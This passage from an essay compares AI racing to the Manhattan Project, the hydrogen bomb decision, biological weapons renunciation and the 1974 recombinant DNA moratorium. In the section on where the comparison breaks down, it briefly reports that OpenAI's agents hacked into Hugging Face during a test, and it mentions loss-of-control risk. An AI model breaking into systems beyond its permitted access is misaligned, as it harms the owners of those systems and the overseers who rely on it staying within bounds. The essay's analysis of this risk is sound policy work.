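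| November 1944 | Samuel Goudsmit concludes that Germany has no bomb and will not have one soon |
| Spring 1945 | Captured scientists, papers and materials settle the question |

Goudsmit was the scientific head of Alsos, a mission that followed the Allied armies across Europe to seize German nuclear research. According to HistoryNet, his team found many of the papers it needed in Strasbourg, where the Germans had installed several leading scientists at the university.

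Groves reasoned correctly that failing to find a bomb programme did not prove there was none, but each failed search should still have made one seem less likely. Suppose the Allies had put the probability of a German programme at 50 per cent, and each of two independent searches had an 80 per cent chance of detecting one if it existed. The probability would fall to 17 per cent if the first search found nothing, and to 4 per cent if the second also found nothing. A 4 per cent chance of a German programme might still have justified urgent work, but Groves wanted certainty, which only the occupation of Germany could provide.

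By then the project no longer depended on the German threat. Vannevar Bush, who oversaw American war research, and President Roosevelt had discussed using the bomb on Japan as early as June 1943. In Wellerstein's account, the project's purpose gradually shifted from deterring a German bomb to building a weapon for first use against a country that had no atomic bomb.

### Rotblat, the Franck Report and the Szilard petition

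Joseph Rotblat, a Polish physicist who came to Los Alamos with the British delegation, left when his reason for being there no longer applied, and sailed for Britain on Christmas Eve 1944. According to Wellerstein, he was the only scientist at the laboratory to leave once it became clear that Germany was no longer the target. In March, Groves had shocked him by remarking over dinner that the real purpose of the bomb was to subdue the Soviets.

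In *Rotblat Account*, an extract from a later essay, Rotblat explained why others stayed on the Manhattan Project. The most common reason was curiosity about whether the bomb would work. Some hoped it would save American lives by ending the war with Japan, and others feared for their careers. He thought most had no moral qualms.

Rotblat's departure made little difference to the work, because he was one physicist and could not try to persuade others to follow him. Security officers forbade him to discuss his reasons, and he agreed to tell colleagues that he was worried about his wife in Poland.

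The next protest came from the Chicago laboratory. Its scientists had largely solved their main problems and had time to think about the post-war world, according to CERN Courier. Seven of them, led by the German refugee James Franck, completed a report for Stimson on June 11, 1945. *The Franck Report* (Franck, Hughes and colleagues, 1945) argued that neither secrecy nor control of uranium could preserve an American monopoly for more than a few years. The scientists wanted the United States to demonstrate the bomb on a desert or barren island before representatives of the United Nations. They feared that dropping it on Japan without warning would destroy the trust needed for an agreement to control nuclear weapons.

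They also had an argument for readers who thought an arms race inevitable. If rivals did not know for certain that a bomb could work, they would enter the race later and less eagerly, giving America more time to build up its stockpile. So even someone who cared only about staying ahead had a reason not to use the bomb early. The same reasoning could apply to an AI developer, since releasing a model can show followers that an approach works, as OpenAI's o1 did.

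Franck took the report to Washington the next day, but an aide to Stimson misled him and he did not present it in person, according to the Nuclear Museum. A panel of four senior project scientists, including Fermi and J. Robert Oppenheimer, the head of Los Alamos, then rejected a demonstration. "We see no acceptable alternative to direct military use," they wrote.

Szilard tried a petition in July. Its final version argued that atomic attacks on Japan could not be justified until the United States had published its peace terms in detail and given Japan a chance to surrender. The Nuclear Museum's *Leo Szilard’s Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) reports that between 65 and 150 people signed its drafts. Many workers could not have signed, because they did not know they were building a bomb. At Oak Ridge, in Tennessee, military authorities stopped the petition as a security risk. At Los Alamos,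 Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it. Groves insisted that it go through official channels and did not pass it to Stimson's office until August. An assistant there filed it as secret, and neither Stimson nor President Truman saw it.

Neither the Franck Report nor the petition asked anyone to stop building the bomb, and their signatories did not threaten to stop work. By mid-1945 such a threat would have had little effect, at least from the Chicago scientists, because the project already had the knowledge it needed from them. Scientists had much more influence in 1939 and 1940, when they were urging governments to begin.

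### How far talent set the pace

Refugees did much to start the project. *Atomic Energy for Military Purposes (The Smyth Report)*, the US government's official 1945 account, credits a small group of foreign-born physicists with the early secrecy campaign and the first appeals for government support. According to the report, American-born physicists were not used to thinking of their science as a source of weapons.

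The most important technical argument also came from refugees. In March 1940 two physicists in Birmingham, Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, worked out in a few days how a bomb made of nearly pure uranium-235, the rare form of uranium, could explode. They badly underestimated how much uranium it would need, but they had the essential physics right and gave the British government something it could act on. In May 1941 an American review committee was still describing a type of bomb that would not have worked well.

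The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion, most of which went on factories to make uranium-235 and plutonium. The table uses figures from Popp and colleagues.

| Site | Work | Cost | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oak Ridge | Enriching uranium | $1.2 billion | 60% |
| Hanford | Making plutonium | $390 million | 20% |
| Los Alamos | Designing and building the bombs | $74 million | 4% |

The project's workforce peaked at about 125,000 in mid-1944, many of them construction workers. By August 1945 roughly 485,000 people had worked on it, or about one American in 250. Los Alamos employed some 2,500 scientists, engineers and technicians at its peak. So many workers left Hanford, in Washington state, that the company building it hired more than 94,000 people to maintain an average workforce of 22,500. By the end of the war, Oak Ridge was using almost 1 per cent of the electricity generated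 in the United States.

These factories largely determined when the uranium bomb would be ready. By mid-August 1945, Oak Ridge had made only about 70 kilograms of enriched uranium, enough for one bomb. More physicists could not have made the machines run much faster. The plutonium bomb depended more on talent, because the explosives that compressed its plutonium needed detonators synchronised to about a millionth of a second. Popp and colleagues call this the hardest problem that Los Alamos solved. The laboratory's 4 per cent share of the budget therefore understates its contribution.

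Germany had also lost many of these scientists by dismissing them, though this does not fully explain why it never built a bomb. Popp and colleagues think the remaining physicists could have repeated Frisch and Peierls's work but never tried. They also conclude that Germany lacked the resources for a uranium bomb but might have made a few plutonium bombs if it had begun a large project by about mid-1940.

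If the refugee scientists had refused to help, they might have delayed the Allied bomb by more than any group of scientists could have in 1945. But they also had the most reason to fear Hitler, and those at Los Alamos were convinced they were in a close race. An AI firm would find it similarly hard to hold back if its best researchers joined because they fear what a rival would do with the technology.

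### Espionage and the Soviet bomb

The Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb on August 29, 1949, a little over four years after the first American test. Franck and colleagues had predicted that other countries would need three or four years to overcome the American head start.

Espionage helped the Soviet Union build an atomic bomb sooner. Klaus Fuchs, a German refugee physicist in the British delegation at Los Alamos, and Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, each gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Soviet scientists closely copied the design for their first test. Historians often estimate that this saved them a year or two. The Soviet Union still had to produce its own plutonium, which meant finding uranium ore, building reactors and learning to separate the plutonium.

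The Soviet Union also learned a good deal without spies. The bombing of Hiroshima showed that an atomic bomb worked, and within days the US government published the Smyth Report, which described in general terms how the project had made the material for its bombs. Groves's security rules limited debate about the bomb among American scientists more than they hindered the Soviet Union from copying it.

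A stolen AI model would spread faster than a stolen bomb design. Anyone with enough chips could run the model at once, without first building a plutonium plant like Hanford. Training a better model would still require computing power and skilled staff, so the leader would keep part of its advantage in developing new ones.

### Who compares AI to the Manhattan Project

People compare AI development to the Manhattan Project for opposite purposes. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program" to reach AGI first. Others use the comparison as a warning. Axios reported that Alex Zhao, an OpenAI research scientist who signed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition, used it to argue that fear of falling behind could lead governments to tolerate catastrophic risks. In 2023 the writer Samuel Hammond called for a project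 on the scale of the Manhattan Project, but for AI safety.

Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, doubt the premise of the commission's proposal. They wrote in October that China did not appear to be racing towards superintelligence, and that neither country showed the secrecy or tight technology controls of the nuclear arms race. They warned that American talk of a race could push China into one. The US government tightened its restrictions on Chinese AI firms the following month, which weakens their point about technology controls.

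Their argument recalls the mistake about Germany, but the United States knows far more about Chinese AI than it knew about German physics. Anyone can download and test a leading Chinese model. American officials are more likely to be wrong about China's intentions, or about a secret project, than about what its released models can do.

### Where the comparison breaks down

The Manhattan Project belonged to one government, which could have ordered it to stop. Groves could keep a petition from the president because he controlled the only route to him. No single person controls American AI development, and nobody could have suppressed the "Pacing the Frontier" petition in the same way. AI firms' employees can speak more freely than Szilard's colleagues could, but they have to persuade several employers. A single national project of the kind the commission proposed would end the race among American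 firms, but it could also intensify the race with China and leave staff with nowhere else to work.

Success was also easier to recognise in 1945, because a bomb either exploded or did not, and an almost finished one was useless in war. AI competition may have no comparable end point. A firm that slows down can usually speed up again, whereas a country at war could not expect its enemy to wait. This difference would be smaller if an AI that improves itself gave its developer a permanent lead.

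Atomic bombs did most of their harm when governments chose to use them, so Franck could reasonably propose building the bomb, showing it to the world and then holding it back. An AI system may cause harm before anyone decides to release it, as happened when OpenAI's agents hacked into Hugging Face during a test. Rendall and colleagues consider loss of control a risk that earlier arms races did not involve. If developers share that risk, each has a reason to hold back that the Allies did not have in 1942, because an American bomb programme posed little danger of destroying America by accident.

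In 1942 some Manhattan Project physicists worried that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere. They went ahead after calculating that it would not. Before building a more capable model, AI developers have no equally reliable way to calculate whether it will stay under control.

Joliot's refusal is still relevant because a developer outside an agreement can publish what its members withhold, as open-weight developers can today. The experience of the Chicago scientists applies even more directly to AI staff. The scientists began to organise against using the bomb when their part of the work was nearly done and the project could manage without them. AI researchers who want to influence the pace of development may face the same problem sooner than they expect, because they are building systems meant to do their jobs.

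## Other cases in which one side held back

The United States began the Manhattan Project for fear that Germany would get an atomic bomb first, but Germany was not building one. In 1949, after the Soviet Union tested its own atomic bomb, the US government's scientific advisers recommended against developing the hydrogen bomb in response, and President Truman overruled them. In 1969 President Nixon gave up biological weapons, while the Soviet Union secretly built more. In 1974 a few biologists asked their field to stop certain experiments with recombinant DNA, and other researchers complied. These outcomes depended largely on how much rivals could see of each other's work and how much they lost by holding back.

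### The hydrogen bomb, 1949 to 1952

A hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light atoms, and adding cheap fuel makes it more powerful almost without limit. In 1949 nobody knew how to build one. After the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb that August, Edward Teller and other physicists pressed for an all-out American effort to build a hydrogen bomb. They had the support of Lewis Strauss, one of the five members of the Atomic Energy Commission, which ran the US nuclear programme. The commission asked its scientific advisers for their opinion.

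The General Advisory Committee (1949), which Oppenheimer chaired, estimated that a concerted effort had a better than even chance of producing a hydrogen bomb within five years. All eight members present still opposed an all-out programme. Six of them, including Oppenheimer, wanted the United States to renounce the weapon unconditionally and so limit war "by example". If the Soviet Union built one anyway, they argued, America's large stock of atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate. Time's *The Oppenheimer Case* reported that Oppenheimer agreed at his 1954 security hearing that the six had opposed the programme itself, not just a crash version of it.

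The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, proposed inviting all nations to pledge not to develop the weapon. The pledge needed no inspectors, because nobody could be sure that a hydrogen bomb worked without testing it, and Fermi and Rabi thought the United States could probably detect a test from outside the country that conducted it. American instruments had just detected the Soviet atomic test, though Holloway notes in *New Light on Early Soviet Bomb Secrets* that the detection system was ready only just in time. The system could not detect design work, so a country could have prepared in secret up to the day of its first test.

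The U.S. Atomic Energy Commission split three to two against building the hydrogen bomb. Its memorandum to Truman, *Development of a “Super” Bomb* (1949), estimated that the Soviet Union could probably develop one in about the same time as the United States. Even the two commissioners in favour, Strauss and Gordon Dean, wanted to approach Moscow secretly about arms control first.

Truman made his decision on January 31, 1950, in a meeting that lasted seven minutes. McGeorge Bundy, a former national security adviser, described the meeting in a 1982 essay in The New York Review of Books. Truman asked whether the Russians could build the bomb, and when his advisers nodded, he replied that "we have no choice." He did not ask whether they would still build it if the United States held back. David Tan's model also treats the rival's decision as fixed.

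Bundy thought Truman chose rightly among the options in front of him, but that a ban on hydrogen bomb tests would have been better. The commission's memorandum mentioned Fermi and Rabi's condition in one sentence, so Bundy slightly overstated the case when he wrote that nobody had presented any such alternative to the president. But no official studied it, and strict secrecy kept outsiders from arguing for it. In early 1952 Vannevar Bush urged the secretary of state, Dean Acheson, to seek a ban before the first American test. By then the programme had too much technical success and political support to be stopped, and the test went ahead in November.

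#### What Soviet records show

Bundy had seen no evidence that Soviet leaders hesitated. German Goncharov, who worked on Soviet hydrogen bombs, later found some in the Russian presidential archive. Soviet physicists had been studying the hydrogen bomb since 1946. According to Goncharov's *Beginnings of the Soviet H-Bomb Program*, the government ordered feasibility studies in June 1948, after Klaus Fuchs handed over details of early American designs. That autumn, Andrei Sakharov devised a workable design, the "Layer Cake", which alternated layers of uranium and fusion fuel.

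By mid-1949 Soviet officials had recommendations for a larger research effort. But Goncharov reports in *The Race Accelerates* that the leadership put off any new decision until Truman's announcement. A committee took up the matter within four days, and on February 26 the government ordered the construction of a hydrogen bomb.

This is the best evidence that American restraint might have gained time, but it does not prove that Truman's announcement caused the Soviet decision. The Soviet Union had tested its first atomic bomb only five months earlier and might have turned to the hydrogen bomb next anyway. For restraint to work, Soviet leaders would also have had to believe an American promise. Still, Holloway concludes that each American step, including the tests of 1952 and 1954, made the Soviet effort more urgent. The United States knew nothing about that effort until August 1953 and assumed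 that the Soviet Union was working as hard as it could.

In *The Debate over the Hydrogen Bomb*, the physicist Herbert York estimated the risk of holding back. He assumed that the Soviet Union would have ignored American restraint, and that the United States would have started its own crash programme after the Soviet test of August 1953. The bomb tested then, Sakharov's Layer Cake, was less powerful than the largest American atomic bomb. The table gives York's dates for the first full-scale hydrogen bomb, a type of weapon with no fixed limit on its explosive power.

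| Scenario | United States | Soviet Union |
|---|---|---|
| What happened | November 1952 | November 1955 |
| Most probable result of US restraint | September 1955 to April 1956 | 1957 or 1958 |
| Worst plausible result of US restraint | September 1955 to April 1956 | November 1955 |

Even in the worst case, the two countries would have finished within months of each other, and the United States would have had far more atomic bombs in the meantime. York thought it more likely that the Soviet Union would have been delayed, because without American tests its designers would not have known that a much better design existed. Goncharov's account partly supports this. Soviet designers discovered the key principle in March and April 1954, soon after a huge American test convinced them that an effective method existed. But they had begun looking for such a design before the first American test in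 1952.

Bundy accepted York's technical argument but thought that no president could have survived politically if the Soviet Union had made a breakthrough after the United States held back alone. The pledge that Fermi and Rabi proposed would have reduced that danger, because a Soviet test would then have broken a public promise and justified an American programme.

### Biological weapons after 1969

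On November 25, 1969, the United States announced that it was ending its offensive biological weapons programme. Tucker and Mahan (2009) write in *President Nixon’s Decision to Renounce the U.S. Offensive Biological Weapons Program* that both superpowers had advanced capabilities by then. Time's *Banning the Germs* reported that the Pentagon wanted to keep matching the Soviet Union and that Nixon rejected its argument. The United States destroyed its stocks in 1971 and 1972.

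Nixon's motives were probably not purely ethical. Issues in Science and Technology's *Biological warfare* suggests that American planners feared germ weapons would become a "poor man's atomic bomb". The United States had a large nuclear arsenal, so it had much to gain if nobody else acquired a cheap substitute. Renouncing germ weapons let it imply that they had little military use, although its secret trials had shown that they could kill on a massive scale. The government was also facing criticism over its use of herbicides in Vietnam.

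The renunciation helped produce a treaty. Leitenberg explains in *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* that Britain proposed a ban on biological weapons alone, and that the Soviet Union opposed this proposal until 1971. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. It banned the development, production and stockpiling of these weapons but did not provide for inspections. A member that suspected a breach could complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

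The Soviet Union signed the treaty while greatly expanding its own programme. Federation of American Scientists' *The History of the Soviet Biological Weapons Program* calls it by far the largest and most sophisticated that any country ever ran, and dates its end to the 1990s at the earliest. Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas concluded, in a history summarised by Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012), that Moscow had increased its production of anthrax weapons at least partly because it wrongly believed the United States was doing the same. Leitenberg told the U.S. House of Representatives in 2014 that false Soviet accusations of American germ warfare, which began in 1949, continued for years after the American renunciation.

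Other countries took a long time to establish what the Soviet Union was doing. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people, but Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. A Soviet scientist who defected to Britain in 1989 revealed how large the programme was, and the United States and Britain formally protested on May 15, 1990. According to a presentation from the University of Maryland (2013), Ken Alibek, a senior official in the programme, delivered the draft reply to a deputy foreign minister, who told him, "I know that none of what is written here is true."

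#### Whether the United States was worse off

The Soviet Union never attacked the United States with biological weapons, and there is no clear evidence that its secret programme gave it any advantage in the Cold War. The people known to have died because of the programme were Soviet citizens. The United States could still deter an attack with nuclear weapons, and building more biological weapons would not have protected Americans from Soviet ones.

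The United States underestimated the danger from the Soviet programme, so it saw less reason to prepare vaccines and treatments. The two countries never went to war, so it is not known how much this would have mattered. Restraint was also safer for the United States than it would have been for a country without nuclear weapons.

The United States was better off giving up biological weapons whatever the Soviet Union did, so the case was neither a prisoner's dilemma nor a stag hunt. This is also why the United States did not rearm after learning of the Soviet breach. It had nuclear weapons to rely on instead, whereas an AI firm that stopped training new models would have no such substitute.

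### Recombinant DNA, 1974 and 1975

Soviet weapons scientists later used genetic engineering, which American biologists began developing in the early 1970s. The technique joins pieces of DNA from different organisms into recombinant DNA, which bacteria can copy as they multiply. Some biologists worried that a harmless gut bacterium carrying genes from a tumour virus might escape from a laboratory and spread cancer.

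In April 1974, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford University, gathered a small group of scientists to consider the risks of recombinant DNA research. In July they published a letter asking researchers everywhere to suspend some experiments until an international conference could assess the dangers. The pause covered experiments with animal tumour viruses and experiments that would make bacteria more toxic or more resistant to drugs, according to Time's *Doomsday*. Many scientists protested, but the National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* says that everyone observed the moratorium. A breach in a secret military laboratory would probably have gone undetected.

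The conference met in February 1975 at Asilomar, in California. It recommended that most of the suspended work resume, with stricter precautions for experiments judged riskier. The precautions were both physical, such as sealed cabinets and filtered air, and biological, such as weakened bacteria that could not survive outside a laboratory. Participants also agreed to keep postponing the most dangerous experiments. In 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of biomedical research, turned the recommendations into detailed guidelines for the laboratories it supported.

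#### Why the moratorium held

Few laboratories could do the experiments in 1974, and their leaders knew one another. Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer, who had developed the basic technique, signed the letter, so the people best placed to race ahead had agreed to wait. In 1939, by contrast, Frédéric Joliot led one of the strongest groups in his field and refused Leo Szilard's request for secrecy.

Biologists also had little to gain by cheating in secret, because their rewards came from publishing, and a paper describing a forbidden experiment would have revealed the breach. They also depended on public funders, who could refuse their next grant. The funders had no formal means of enforcing the rules until 1976, but scientists already had reason not to offend them in 1974.

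Money mattered less than it does in AI. Stanford filed for a patent on the basic technique in November 1974, during the moratorium, so some people already saw its commercial value. But no company yet depended on selling products made with it, and Boyer did not co-found Genentech, one of the first biotechnology companies, until 1976. The NIH guidelines did not legally bind private companies, which might have made a later moratorium harder to maintain.

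Finally, the pause lasted just seven months, covered only some experiments and ended with a conference. Researchers who complied could keep working on other problems and expect rivals to restart at about the same time. The biologists would have found a pause of several years harder to accept.

Nobody has isolated the effect of any one of these conditions, since they all held at once. The feared epidemics never came, and NIH relaxed its guidelines within a few years. The moratorium shows that competing scientists can stop together, but not that stopping prevented a disaster.

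### What more than one case supports

| | Hydrogen bomb | Biological weapons | Recombinant DNA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who held back | Nobody, though US advisers proposed it | The United States | Every laboratory known to be in the field |
| What rivals knew | The US could detect Soviet tests but not design work | Moscow wrongly thought the US was still producing weapons | Researchers knew one another and published their results |
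| How rivals responded | Moscow ordered a bomb within four weeks of Truman's decision | Moscow signed a ban and secretly expanded its programme | Other laboratories stopped too |
| What decided the outcome | Truman's belief that Moscow could build the bomb | No inspections, but a US nuclear deterrent | A short, cheap pause backed by leaders of the field |

Both Cold War cases suggest that governments respond to what they believe about a rival, whether or not it is true, so restraint that a rival cannot see may get no response. American officials assumed that the Soviet hydrogen bomb programme was going at full speed when Soviet leaders had not yet decided to build one. Soviet officials thought the United States was still making anthrax weapons after it had stopped.

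Restraint also lasted where the side holding back gave up little. The United States kept its nuclear weapons, and the biologists lost only a few months. The six advisers argued that the United States would also give up little by forgoing the hydrogen bomb, because atomic bombs would be enough for retaliation. Truman decided to develop the hydrogen bomb, so their argument was never tested.

An agreement was more likely to hold if cheats had to reveal themselves to benefit. Biologists had to publish their work to get credit for it, but the Soviet Union could keep a secret arsenal for use in war. AI developers must release models to earn money from them, but they can also benefit from unreleased models by using them in their own research.

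Leading by example had different results in these cases. Other biologists followed Berg's group, while the Soviet Union publicly accepted the American limit but secretly ignored it. Unlike the superpowers, the biologists shared a professional community and the same funders.

### How the choice of cases can mislead

Three famous cases cannot show how often restraint works. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), the legal scholar Matthijs Maas argues that countries have delayed or abandoned a surprising number of technologies that many people at the time thought inevitable. Maas has listed about 160 candidate cases, but many still need proper study, and some may not involve restraint. Electric cars, for example, lost to petrol cars a century ago at least partly because their batteries were poor.

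The historical record could make restraint look more or less successful than it was, since a dramatic moratorium attracts attention but a weapon that nobody built leaves little to write about. Suppose that people had tried to hold back 100 technologies and succeeded with 20. If historians wrote about half of the successes and a tenth of the failures, readers would see ten successes and eight failures, a success rate of 56 per cent. If those proportions were reversed, the apparent rate would be 5 per cent.

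Studying less famous cases would help. *What we've learned so far from our technological temptations project* (Korzekwa, 2023) draws on studies of geoengineering, nuclear power and trials that deliberately infect volunteers. Researchers can also misjudge a case by studying it too soon. In 1978, before the anthrax leak at Sverdlovsk, a historian could reasonably have listed the ban on biological weapons as a success.
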